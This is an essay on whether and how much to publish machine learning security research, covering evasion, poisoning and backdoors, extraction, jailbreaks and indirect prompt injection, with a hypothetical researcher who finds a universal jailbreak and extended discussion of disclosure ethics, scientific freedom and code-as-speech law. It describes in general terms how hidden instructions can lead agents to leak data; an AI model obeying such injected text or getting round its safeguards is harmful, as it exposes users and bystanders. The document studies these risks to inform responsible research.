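# Open publication and the prevention of harm in machine learning security research

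## What machine learning security researchers publish, and why it can do harm

Machine learning security research is the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems. A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour largely from training examples and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, the vision systems of driverless cars and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are all machine learning systems. Researchers build and publish both attacks and defences, usually in papers that anyone can read and often with the code attached.

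Publishing machine learning security research lets other people check the results, repair the systems and hold the companies behind them to account. It can also give a working method of attack to someone who wants to steal, damage property or hurt people. The dispute over open publication is about what a researcher should release, when, and to whom, if the same paper does both.

Machine learning security researchers publish a great deal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

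### The kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. Researchers have used this method to make vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the damage appears once the model is in use. A poisoned model may behave normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor.

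In an extraction attack, the attacker questions a model and studies its answers, without tampering with anything. This can reveal parts of the model's construction, which its owner may regard as a trade secret, or pieces of the training data, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

Chatbots brought two further kinds of attack. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, and it is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request. The other kind is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or e-mail that the chatbot reads, and the model may follow them as though they came from the user. This attack matters most for agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions, because an agent with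 access to somebody's mailbox can forward the contents to a stranger.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection hurt different people. The person who jailbreaks a model is normally its user, and any harm falls on someone else. Vassilev and colleagues point out that when the attack is prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions, the user is often the victim. A company therefore has an obvious commercial reason to protect its customers from prompt injection, but a less direct reason to stop jailbreaks, since the people at risk may not be its customers.

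Many attacks also transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model works on others. A researcher can develop a jailbreak on a model that anyone can download and find that it also works on commercial products whose inner workings are secret. Publishing an attack on one model may therefore expose several others, and the researcher may not know which ones.

### Why researchers build attacks

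Cryptographers can often prove, under stated assumptions, that a scheme is secure. No such proofs exist for the machine learning methods in wide use, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice. The only way to find out whether such a defence works is to try hard to break it. Weak attacks are misleading, because a poor defence that survives them looks the same as a good one.

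Published defences have repeatedly proved weaker than their original tests suggested. Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor told a July 2022 seminar that many proposed defences had given "a false sense of robustness" (*Security of Machine Learning*, edited by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues). The attacks in the original tests had failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defences, which more rigorous testers later broke. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), found the same problem with chatbots. The researchers got past all twelve of the recently published defences they tested, most with a success rate above 90%, although the inventors of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used a different test for each defence, so the percentages can't be used to rank the twelve, but they do show that anyone who relied on the near-zero figures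 would have greatly overestimated the protection those defences gave.

Vassilev and colleagues say that the inventors of a defence should do this work themselves, but that it is difficult and slow, so the tests are often lax. Inventors also have an obvious stake in their defence surviving. Outsiders who publish attacks supply a check that would otherwise be missing. Some of these outsiders work for companies that sell or run the kind of system under attack. Nasr and Carlini's team, for example, included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

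Attack research can also show which defences work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to get models to reveal planted secrets, made by a program that revised its attacks based on earlier failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A separate filter, which checked each answer before it reached the user, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. This finding is useful to anyone building a product, though a planted secret is probably easier for a filter to recognise than dangerous advice.

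*Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023) sets out a ten-year vision for the research across computer security that the US National Science Foundation funds. It draws on a workshop with 87 participants, most of them academics. Its section on offensive security makes a general case for this sort of work, giving three reasons to support it.

Building attacks is useful for three reasons. First, it improves defences. Google's kCTF programme, for example, pays outsiders up to $133,337 for breaking into a copy of the company's own set-up. Google pays even when the underlying flaw is already public, because it wants to learn the technique. Its engineers then strengthen the defences, and the next entrant has to find another way in. Second, it helps software makers decide which bugs to fix first. Researchers now report more bugs than software makers have the staff to fix,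 and building an attack on a bug is a good way to learn whether it is dangerous. Third, people who design defences need to know where an attacker can get in, and they learn this best by trying to break in themselves.

The document also calls for equal funding for offensive and defensive research. It compares the field with cryptography, where people build a scheme, others break it, and the next scheme is better. In computer security, it argues, defenders have learned about new attacks mostly when criminals used them, which has slowed progress. It also notes that in the mid-2000s many companies objected to universities teaching students how to break into systems, fearing the students would turn to crime, but that such teaching is now routine.

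These are good reasons for doing offensive research, but less complete reasons for publishing it. In the best example, kCTF, entrants send their attacks to Google, which can fix the flaws. Nothing in the example requires releasing the attacks to the public at the same time. McDaniel and Koushanfar themselves attach conditions to the work, including approval by an ethics board, a plan for assessing risks, and responsible disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system before telling the public.

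The case for publishing attacks is different in machine learning. Attacks are needed more because researchers have no proofs of security to rely on. But their benefit is less certain, because a model's bad behaviour usually can't be fixed by correcting a single faulty line, as a programmer can do in ordinary software.

### What a publication contains, and whom it affects

"Publishing an attack" covers very different acts. In rough order of how much they hand to the reader, a publication may contain:

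- the bare claim that a flaw exists in some product or kind of model
- an explanation in words of why the attack works
- measurements of how often it succeeds, and against which models
- worked examples, such as inputs that succeeded
- a step-by-step outline of the method, or the full code
- a ready-made tool, with any trained models it needs and instructions for use

An artifact is anything released beyond the text of the paper: code, data, prompts, tools, or a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sets out a similar scale for AI research in general, from a vague description to source code with tutorials. It argues that the more is shared, the less skill a reader needs. This applies equally to thieves and to honest readers who want to repeat the experiment.

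Attackers can also use tools that were made for protection. Artists can now download poisoning tools, which subtly alter their pictures so that a company that trains a model on them without permission gets a worse model. Their makers meant them to protect copyright, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that the tools also raise the risk of large-scale attacks on training data.

The vendor, meaning the company or project that makes or runs the affected system and could fix it, has the most direct interest in a publication. The vendor gets information from a published attack, and has to pay for the repair and suffer some embarrassment. Users get a warning and can switch off a feature or change to another product. But until somebody repairs the flaw, they are more exposed than before, and many of them will never hear of the paper.

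Bystanders are even worse off, because they can do little with a warning. A pedestrian does not choose the vision system of the car coming towards her, and a patient whose records were used to train a medical model may not know that the model exists.

Other researchers need the details to check a claim or build a defence against the attack. Vendors can unintentionally make this harder. A working group at the 2022 seminar observed that once a vendor has patched or updated a live system, nobody can repeat an experiment on the old version.

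It is hard to establish how many attackers there are and how much they take from the research literature. Kathrin Grosse described to the same seminar an interview study with 15 industry practitioners and a survey of 139. Evasion and poisoning had both occurred in practice, but neither seemed frequent yet. This evidence gives no reason to think the threat is imaginary, but it is too old to measure the current threat because it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which the number of people with daily access to a powerful model they could attack grew enormously.

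### A researcher with an attack that not everyone can fix

In a hypothetical case, Joana Pereira, a doctoral student, studies jailbreaks on a small model that anyone can download, and finds a universal one. She then tries it on four companies' models, and all four give her detailed help with crimes they ordinarily refuse to discuss.

Two of the companies are large and run their models on their own servers, so each could probably block the attack within weeks. The third is a small firm that sells a chatbot to other businesses. It has no security staff and does not answer her e-mails. The fourth gave its model away, and thousands of copies now run on computers it does not control, so a fix would reach only the people who chose to install it.

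Pereira has a draft paper, a program that produces the attack, and a few hundred prompts that work. She does not know whether anyone else has found the same flaw. If she publishes everything tomorrow, people who could not have devised the attack themselves will be able to use it on all four companies' models. If she publishes nothing, the companies can go on describing their safeguards as effective, customers will believe them, and anyone who has found the flaw independently can exploit it undisturbed. Waiting until every affected model is safe would mean never publishing, because the fourth company's model will never be safe.

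*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their default safety settings on. All three gave up every planted secret, though Anthropic's model took longer than the other two. This weakness involved leaking secrets, not helping with crimes, but it too affected models from different companies.

### Does the field need its own rules on openness?

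In 2018 Brundage and colleagues, a group of 26 from universities, AI companies and civil-liberties and policy organisations, asked whether research on attacking machine learning should go through a risk assessment before publication, to decide how open it should be. They noted that biologists and computer security researchers already did something similar. They did not recommend it outright, because they thought it might be premature while few critical systems used AI and nobody knew which findings mattered most for security. They also worried that a company could cite public safety when it only wanted to protect a commercial secret, and they asked anyone who restricted publication to give reasons in public.

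In their appendix, they asked whom a researcher should notify, how long before publication, and what counts as a patch for a model. Pereira would have to answer these questions. They also raised the more radical possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private warnings unnecessary.

The results of Nasr and colleagues make that presumption look sensible as a description of the technology, but it is much less useful as a rule for publishing. A reader who already assumes that all four companies' models can be broken still gains something from Pereira's program, because knowing that an attack is possible does not give the reader the means to carry it out.

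The reason for thinking such rules premature is much weaker now than it was in 2018. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described language models as an increasingly integral part of software and internet infrastructure, with millions of people using chatbots every day.

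## The freedom to communicate science: what it protects and how far it reaches

A rule on openness would restrict the freedom to communicate science, which scientists value highly. This is the freedom to tell other people what one has found, and how, without someone in power preventing or punishing it. People often confuse it with the freedom to inquire, which covers choosing a question and investigating it, and with other people's claim to receive the results.

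A limit on one of these need not limit the others. If a hospital requires doctors to get patients' consent before an experiment, it restricts how they work but not what they may publish. If Joana Pereira agrees to wait three months before publishing her jailbreak, she can keep experimenting in the meantime. If one of the four companies closes her account, she can no longer experiment on its model, but she can still publish what she has already found. Sending her findings only to the companies gives them what they need without informing their customers.

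In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit considered American export rules that kept Bernstein from freely sharing his encryption software with foreigners. The judges said their concern was his right to speak, not the foreigners' right to hear him. They also recognized that the two are harder to separate in practice, because scientists work from each other's results, so a government that restricts the spread of encryption methods slows down the science of encryption.

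### How much each argument would have a researcher release

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and whoever silences it assumes he can't be wrong. If it is false, they lose the challenge that reminds them why they believe the truth. Often it is partly true, so they lose whatever the accepted view has left out. Mill concluded that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

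A company's belief that its chatbot refuses to help with crimes is of this sort, and Pereira's result disproves it. Mill's argument therefore protects her finding and her reasons for it, but it gives much less protection to her program. Someone who asks her to withhold the program does so because he believes it works, not because he thinks it is false. Mill dealt with dangerous goods separately from opinions. Later in the same book he discusses poisons, which have lawful uses, and accepts that the law may require a seller to record the buyer's name, address and purpose.

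The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a different reason in a 1942 essay on the norms scientists hold one another to. Every discovery builds on other people's earlier discoveries, so the discoverer can claim credit for it but can't own it. It belongs to the scientific community, so a scientist shouldn't keep it secret from her colleagues. This supports releasing methods as well as results, since colleagues build on both. But Merton was concerned with sharing among scientists, which a researcher can do without making anything public. His argument is also about ownership, so it can't settle whether Pereira may withhold her program to protect people it might hurt.

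Replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether the result holds, requires the most detail. The reported success rate of a jailbreak depends on the exact prompts, the version of the model and the rule for counting an answer as a success. A sceptic with only a description in words can't tell whether a different result refutes the paper or comes from a different set-up. The Ninth Circuit judges similarly reasoned that cryptographers can express a method more precisely in source code than in English, and that colleagues can turn the code into a working model and attack it.

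For jailbreaks, though, this argument is strongest where release is most dangerous. The full code doesn't help anyone check a result on a live system that the vendor has since updated. But Pereira's fourth company gave away copies of its model, and researchers will be able to check her program on those copies for as many years as criminals will be able to use it. Replication doesn't require everybody to have the code, however. A few independent teams would probably catch most errors, as long as neither Pereira nor the companies had picked them for being friendly.

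Another argument for this freedom is that it helps hold powerful developers accountable. These companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, and they profit when people believe their claims about safeguards. Outsiders who test the models can expose a false claim only if they are free to report their results.

Accountability requires little detail. A customer of the small firm in Pereira's case needs to know that the chatbot gives detailed help with crimes, what kinds of crime, and how often, but she doesn't need the prompts. If the firm denies everything, Pereira's word is not enough and somebody else has to confirm the result, but one trusted tester who has seen the prompts can do that about as well as the general public could.

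### The human right to science

Under international law, governments also owe people openness in science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, set out its interpretation of these words in *General comment No. 25* (2020).

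The Committee reads Article 15 as giving scientists, "in principle, the right to publish the results of their research". At the least, freedom of research includes sharing data and analysis with policymakers, and with the public "wherever possible". Information about the risks of a technology should be open to everyone without discrimination, and secrecy is in principle contrary to the integrity of science. The right to take part in science also extends beyond professionals to what the Committee calls citizen science. This presumably includes hobbyists who look for jailbreaks, as long as other people can test what they report.

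The UN Committee favors detailed publication. It asks states to promote open science and open-source publication, and to make findings and data from state-funded research accessible to the public. If a public grant pays for Pereira's doctorate, this request would seem to cover her prompts and probably her program.

But the right has limits. According to the Committee, a government may restrict it only by law, only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and only in ways compatible with the nature of the right. If several measures would reasonably achieve the aim, the government must choose the least restrictive, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. Limits on the content of research need especially strict justification, but a government can more readily limit the applications of science, for example to make products safe.

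A jailbreak program is hard to classify under this scheme because it is both a research result and an application that a stranger can run. Under the Committee's procedure, a government could probably justify restricting the program more easily than restricting the paper that explains it. It could hardly justify suppressing both if restricting the program alone would be enough.

These protections have modest legal force. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the general comment does not bind states, so its influence depends on whether they accept it as legitimate. The United States, home to several of the largest AI companies, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

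### A right, or one good among others

Suppose Pereira could foresee every effect of releasing her program and knew that the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit. Whether she may still release it depends on the nature of scientific freedom.

If the freedom to communicate science is a right that only serious harm can override, the researcher may publish unless those who want to stop her show that the harm would be serious. A slight excess of harm over benefit doesn't meet that standard, and neither does embarrassment to the companies or a drop in their sales. American law on stopping a publication in advance comes close to this view. Ninth Circuit judges summarised it as requiring a government that relies on national security to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

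If scientific freedom is instead a good like any other, she should hold the program back. On this view, openness matters for what it produces, mainly better knowledge and safer systems. People should weigh those benefits against other things they care about, without giving freedom special weight or placing a special burden on those who favour restraint.

The UN Committee combines the two readings. It describes a right and requires governments to justify each limit, but the last step of its procedure weighs burdens against benefits. Much law works this way, and the two readings agree in easy cases. Neither gives a reason to suppress the bare finding that four companies' safeguards fail, because the finding is very valuable and helps criminals very little.

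The readings lead to different conclusions when the evidence is thin. Pereira doesn't know whether anyone else has found her jailbreak, or how many people would misuse it. If she has a right to publish, this uncertainty favours release unless someone can show that serious harm is likely. If she is weighing goods, she still has to estimate the risk as best she can, and a small chance of a very large harm may be enough reason not to publish.

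They also differ in how they guide Pereira's decision. A right to publish only permits her to publish, and people have a right to do many things that would be wrong. She can fairly cite that right to an official who wants to stop her, but it doesn't answer a colleague who asks whether she should go ahead. The weighing view can require her either to publish or not to publish. If publication would do more good than harm, she ought to publish, even if she would rather not annoy four companies that might one day employ her.

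For that reason, the two readings seem to suit different people. Governments and vendors often have their own reasons for calling a paper dangerous, so it makes sense to require proof from them. A researcher deciding for herself whether to publish a draft faces no censor, so a right against censorship gives her little guidance.

### Attack code as speech and as a tool

These arguments hold only if releasing a program is a way of communicating. Since the 1990s, American judges have disagreed about whether it is. Their rulings are not binding outside the United States, but their reasoning applies to attack code anywhere.

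As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code and as a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, although it later exempted the paper. Later rules required a licence for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same text on a printed page.

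Bernstein sued under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. In 1999 two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. People write and read source code, but a computer can't run it until another program translates it into machine instructions, known as object code. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that expression is still protected when it has a practical function.

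The third judge, Nelson, thought this missed what the code was for. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use source code to discuss ideas, but argued that few people can read it and that most people who want encryption code want to encrypt things. He concluded that the code was essentially a tool for building an encryption machine.

Bernstein's victory gives only limited support for publishing attack code. The majority called its ruling narrow. It objected to a licensing system that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no appeal to a court, and it declined to hold that all software is expressive. Snuffle also couldn't encrypt anything without a component it lacked, whereas Pereira's program works. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*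 (1999). It later dropped the rehearing as moot.

Two other appeals courts soon took up the question, and the Third Circuit reviewed all three cases before giving its own answer in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

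*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer to attack research. The defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, since programmers use it to communicate with each other, but it upheld the law against distributing such programs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program could make a computer do, which was not speech.

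The 2026 case concerned Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The Third Circuit rejected the idea that all code is speech. The judges observed that some code merely makes a machine perform a task, unlike a musical score, which has only an expressive use. The First Amendment does not cover code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent", they said. To decide whether it covers particular code, a court must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The judges added that a law against distributing viruses or ransomware is not automatically unconstitutional.

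That remark is the part of the ruling closest to attack research, but the judges did not need it to decide the case. They also did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. The company lost because it never explained in its complaint what the files did or what ideas they conveyed. The ruling may not be final. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond, as Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

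Under a test like the Third Circuit's, the same jailbreak could be protected speech in one form and not in another. When Pereira prints a prompt in her paper and explains why it works, she is addressing other researchers. If she builds the prompt into a one-button tool, its users may never read the words it sends, and the tool is close to purely functional.

Jailbreaks also blur the distinction between source code, which people read, and object code, which machines run, because many jailbreaks are ordinary English sentences that the model acts on directly. The Ninth Circuit majority discussed a similar problem in 1999, when it wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech in order to control what that speech does.

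So calling a release "speech" settles less than either side might hope. Pereira's release would be both speech and a tool, and it is sensible to judge the explanation and the tool separately even when she releases them together.

### Restraint without a ban

Much of the pressure on researchers involves no law, and some people conclude that freedom of speech has nothing to do with it. A right to speak does not oblige anyone else to publish what you say. If a journal rejects Pereira's code, she can still post it elsewhere, and the journal's editors are free to choose what they print. Nor has anyone censored her if she chooses to withhold the code herself.

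Both points are correct, and they mean that restraint often wrongs no author. It can still harm readers, because those who need the code to check a result can't do so whether a minister suppressed the code or the author left it out. An editor or researcher who chooses restraint therefore still has to answer the arguments from replication and accountability.

One can also dispute the claim that such restraint is voluntary. A choice is voluntary only if the person could have refused and borne the consequences, and researchers often depend on the companies they study, which can close their accounts, end their grants or decline to hire them. If Pereira drops her paper because she fears one of these responses, the outcome is much the same as if an official had forbidden it.

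The best evidence that fear alone can silence people comes from cases about governments. The Ninth Circuit judges found that some people in cryptography had begun to censor themselves because they feared their statements might affect later licence applications. The judges quoted a Supreme Court ruling that an official's unlimited discretion can have this effect even if he never abuses it.

A recent American visa policy had a similar effect. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) reports that some researchers halted or narrowed their projects after the policy threatened noncitizens with exclusion or deportation for work on content moderation. A federal judge suspended the policy in July 2026, finding that it probably discriminated against one side of a debate.

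A vendor has far less power than a government. It can't deport anyone, and a researcher banned by one company can often study another company's model. But the restraint in these cases comes from fear of someone with wide discretion over something one needs, and a company can have that discretion too. The UN Committee recognizes that private parties can threaten scientific freedom. It asks states to ensure that private investment does not unduly steer research or restrict scientists' freedom, and it cites tobacco companies as an example of funders with a conflict of interest. It also says that a contract may restrict publication only if the restriction is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest.

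Not every request from a vendor is a threat. If one of the large companies asks Pereira to wait a few weeks while it blocks the attack, and she loses nothing by refusing, it has given her a reason and left the decision to her. If it hints that her department's grant depends on her answer, it is using its money to control what she publishes.

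## Harm through publication: what counts and who is responsible

Pereira has a reason to wait, or to leave something out, only if publication would harm somebody. The word "harm" can cover almost any unwelcome result. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) uses it for deaths, injuries and suffering, but also for economic damage, which could include a fall in a company's sales. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of the misuse of language technology, defines harm by the negative effects that the affected groups perceive. This definition helps outsiders notice injuries they might overlook. But people can also suffer harm without perceiving it, for example when someone quietly copies their medical records.

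A narrower definition is more useful to someone deciding what to publish. A publication harms a person if it leaves her worse off in body, mind, liberty or privacy than she would otherwise have been. It harms property if it leads someone to destroy, damage, steal or disable something that belongs to someone else, including money and data.

### Direct damage, added risk and embarrassment

A publication can do damage directly, even if no criminal uses it. Suppose a researcher shows that a chatbot reveals pieces of its training data, and her paper includes twenty phone numbers from its output. The owners of those numbers lose some privacy as soon as anyone reads the paper. The researcher caused this harm herself and could have avoided it by blacking out the digits.

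Most attack papers do no direct damage, but they make it more likely that someone else will do damage later. Only the increase in risk counts, so if a fraudster had a 1% chance of tricking a bank's chatbot before the paper appeared and a 3% chance afterwards, the paper added two percentage points. An extra chance of harm of one in ten thousand for each of a million customers means about a hundred more victims. Added risk is easy to ignore because most of the people exposed to it never suffer, and the victims may never learn that a paper played a part.

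Damage to a vendor's reputation is also a real loss, but it is a weak reason to withhold a finding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that embarrassing disclosures can cost firms billions of dollars. But a company has no right to keep trust that it won with a false claim, and protecting that trust through silence would harm its customers. If the paper exaggerates, for example by applying an old version's failure rate to the current one, the company has a fair complaint and the researcher should correct the figure.

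Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. So if one of the four companies tells Pereira that her paper is dangerous, she should ask who would be hurt and how. If the company can say only that its customers would lose confidence, it is worried about embarrassment.

### How true information creates risk

Bostrom calls the broader problem an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many kinds he lists fit attack research closely.

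A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Pereira's few hundred working prompts are a data hazard because a reader can copy them without understanding why they work.

An idea hazard arises when a general idea is enough to enable harm, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Indirect prompt injection is a good example in machine learning security, because a programmer who has heard that a chatbot may obey instructions hidden in a web page can start writing such instructions.

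An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and anyone who singles out the best ones shortens their search. Suppose fifty little-read papers describe ways to poison training data. A reviewer who ranks them, and reports that one method costs almost nothing and still works on hospital software, saves an attacker months of reading even though every method was already published.

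Withholding information affects each of these hazards differently. Pereira can remove a data hazard by deleting her prompts, but an idea hazard remains if her paper's title reveals the idea. Trying to suppress something can make an attention hazard worse. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A threatening letter from one of the companies could draw similar attention to Pereira's jailbreak, as could a statement in her paper that the prompts are too dangerous to print.

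Bostrom set out to catalogue the hazards rather than measure them, and he doesn't conclude that people should publish less. He thinks the best response is often to disregard the hazards, because ignorance is dangerous too. He also describes a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth. If researchers get used to leaving out whatever a vendor dislikes, readers will no longer be able to tell whether an omission protects the public or the vendor.

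### Forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff wants machine learning researchers to accept that some of their results are "forbidden knowledge", an old term for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People have restricted knowledge because of its nature, usually on religious grounds, or because of the methods needed to get it, such as cruel experiments. Hagendorff is concerned only with knowledge restricted because of the consequences of making it public. Since those consequences depend on politics and culture, a finding that is safe to share in one decade may be dangerous in the next.

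His examples include software that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs, and Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. The makers of Pluribus withheld the full code to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies. He also lists serious vulnerabilities in machine learning itself, so his examples also cover attack research.

Hagendorff assesses such knowledge along five dimensions, which apply to Pereira's case as follows.

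| Dimension | What it asks | Pereira's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How many people could suffer, and how badly? | Possibly high: four companies' models give detailed help with crimes. It depends on which crimes, and how much the help adds. |
| Imminence | Could someone use the knowledge soon? | Yes, if she releases the program, because it works today. |
| Ease of access | Can anyone get the knowledge and the equipment? | Only she has the program now. Anyone can already download the fourth company's model. |
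| Skill needed | Could a beginner use it? | Yes, with the program or the prompts. A description alone would demand much more expertise. |
| Awareness | Would people foresee the misuse, or notice it? | The large companies might notice it on their own servers. Nobody watches the copies of the fourth model. |

Simply adding up the ratings would be misleading. A high score for skill or awareness means less danger, not more, and Hagendorff's table confusingly puts commercially available knowledge under "low" ease of access.

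The table is more useful for showing what Pereira can change. She largely controls how soon a beginner could use her jailbreak, because that depends on where her release falls on Hagendorff's scale from an idea to a ready-made product. She can't change how serious the crimes are or how closely the companies watch their servers.

Hagendorff suggests asking further questions, including whether anyone could trace the harm or put it right. Unlike a death, a stolen payment can be put right, because a bank can refund it. Even with these questions added, the assessment covers the danger of publishing but not the benefits, so Pereira can't decide from it alone whether to go ahead.

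Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argued in 2009 that forbidding science is a mistake. According to Kaffee and colleagues, the pair objected that bans are hard to enforce internationally because countries rarely agree on them, and that laws are too imprecise for a fast-moving field and soon go out of date. They also argued that nobody can reliably predict which advances will have harmful uses, and that people may misuse such laws for their own narrow interests.

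These objections apply well to jailbreak research. If one country banned it, hobbyists elsewhere could carry on. A law broad enough to stop people from building jailbreaks would probably also stop companies from testing their own models, and a law limited to known methods would not cover new ones. A company could also lobby for a ban to keep outsiders from checking its claims.

The objections do less damage to Hagendorff's position than they seem to, because he mainly wants to limit how researchers share results, not what they study. He isn't entirely consistent, since he also writes that where no patch is possible, researchers must refrain from working or publishing in certain areas, and he proposes a state agency that could keep some information classified. The objections count heavily against those proposals but hardly at all against Pereira's decision to leave out her prompts. She knows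 what is in the file, needs no foreign government to agree, and can change her mind later. Only the objection about prediction still applies to her, since she can misjudge the future as easily as a legislator can. According to Kaffee and colleagues, Marchant and Pope themselves would rather outlaw misuse than research, and would leave limits on publication to scientific communities.

### When somebody else does the damage

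Suppose Pereira releases her program and a thief uses it to cheat a pensioner out of his savings. The thief is guilty, but it is less clear whether Pereira is responsible too.

The fact that a thief acted freely does not always excuse the people who helped him. A man who lends a ladder to someone who has just said he will rob the house next door can't defend himself by saying that the robber made his own choice. But the thief's free choice must excuse some of them, because otherwise mapmakers would share the guilt for every burglary.

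Bostrom discusses the physicists who built the atomic bomb. President Truman, not the physicists, decided to drop it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where perhaps 200,000 people died. Bostrom does not judge the physicists, but he argues that scientists who know this history have no excuse for assuming that nothing very bad could come of their own research. Blaming a scientist does not mean blaming the user less, since Pereira can be partly responsible even if the thief is wholly guilty.

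Mill, in *On Liberty*, held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and he tested this principle on speech with an example about corn dealers. Cohen's *Mr JS Mill and the Twitterati* explains that many people in the early nineteenth century hated corn dealers and blamed them for raising prices until the poor starved. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could justly punish a man for saying the same thing to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer". The mob is likely to act on the opinion at once, before anyone can answer the speaker or calm the crowd.

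So the content of a statement alone does not determine whether its author is to blame. Someone who explains Pereira's method at a conference is like the newspaper, but if he posts it in a chat room where people are discussing how to rob the small firm's customers that evening, he is like the speaker outside the house.

Mill's example fits attack research imperfectly, though. His speaker stirs up a mob that already knows how to do damage, whereas Pereira would give criminals who already have a motive the means to act on it. A delay that might calm an angry crowd wouldn't make a program less effective. She also can't limit her readers to researchers if she publishes on a public website. A closer comparison would be a pamphlet on how to pick the lock of the corn dealer's barn, and Mill's defence of the newspaper doesn't obviously extend to that.

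A researcher can have a right to publish and still deserve criticism for doing so, though some researchers think the right settles the matter. Hagendorff repeats a report that mathematicians, when asked whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as a fast way to factor numbers that would break encryption, typically answered that they would post it immediately because it was their right. Mill, by contrast, accepts in *On Liberty* that people can hurt others without violating their rights, and may then deserve punishment "by opinion though not by law". How much criticism Pereira would deserve depends on what she could foresee, how specific her help was, what she intended, and whether she could have made her point more safely.

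A researcher bears more responsibility for misuse of her work when she can foresee who would use it, how, and against whom. Foreseeing some misuse is not enough for blame, because every author can do that if, as Hagendorff assumes, there will always be people with malign motives who exploit whatever is technically possible. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who built the software for predicting sexual orientation, foresaw a more specific harm. They wrote that their findings threatened the privacy and safety of gay people, but published anyway, arguing that withholding the findings would deprive gay people of the chance to protect themselves. They were right that they needed a reason to publish despite this threat, whether or not the one they gave was good enough.

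Researchers can also take too narrow a view by judging a paper only on its own. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advise them to judge the family of methods that will grow out of it, because later work may remove the weakness that makes the original hard to misuse. Their example is research on generating images, which later proved useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. This is good advice for choosing a research project but a poor way to assign blame. Pereira is much more responsible for what her program does on the day she releases it than for what strangers add over the next five years.

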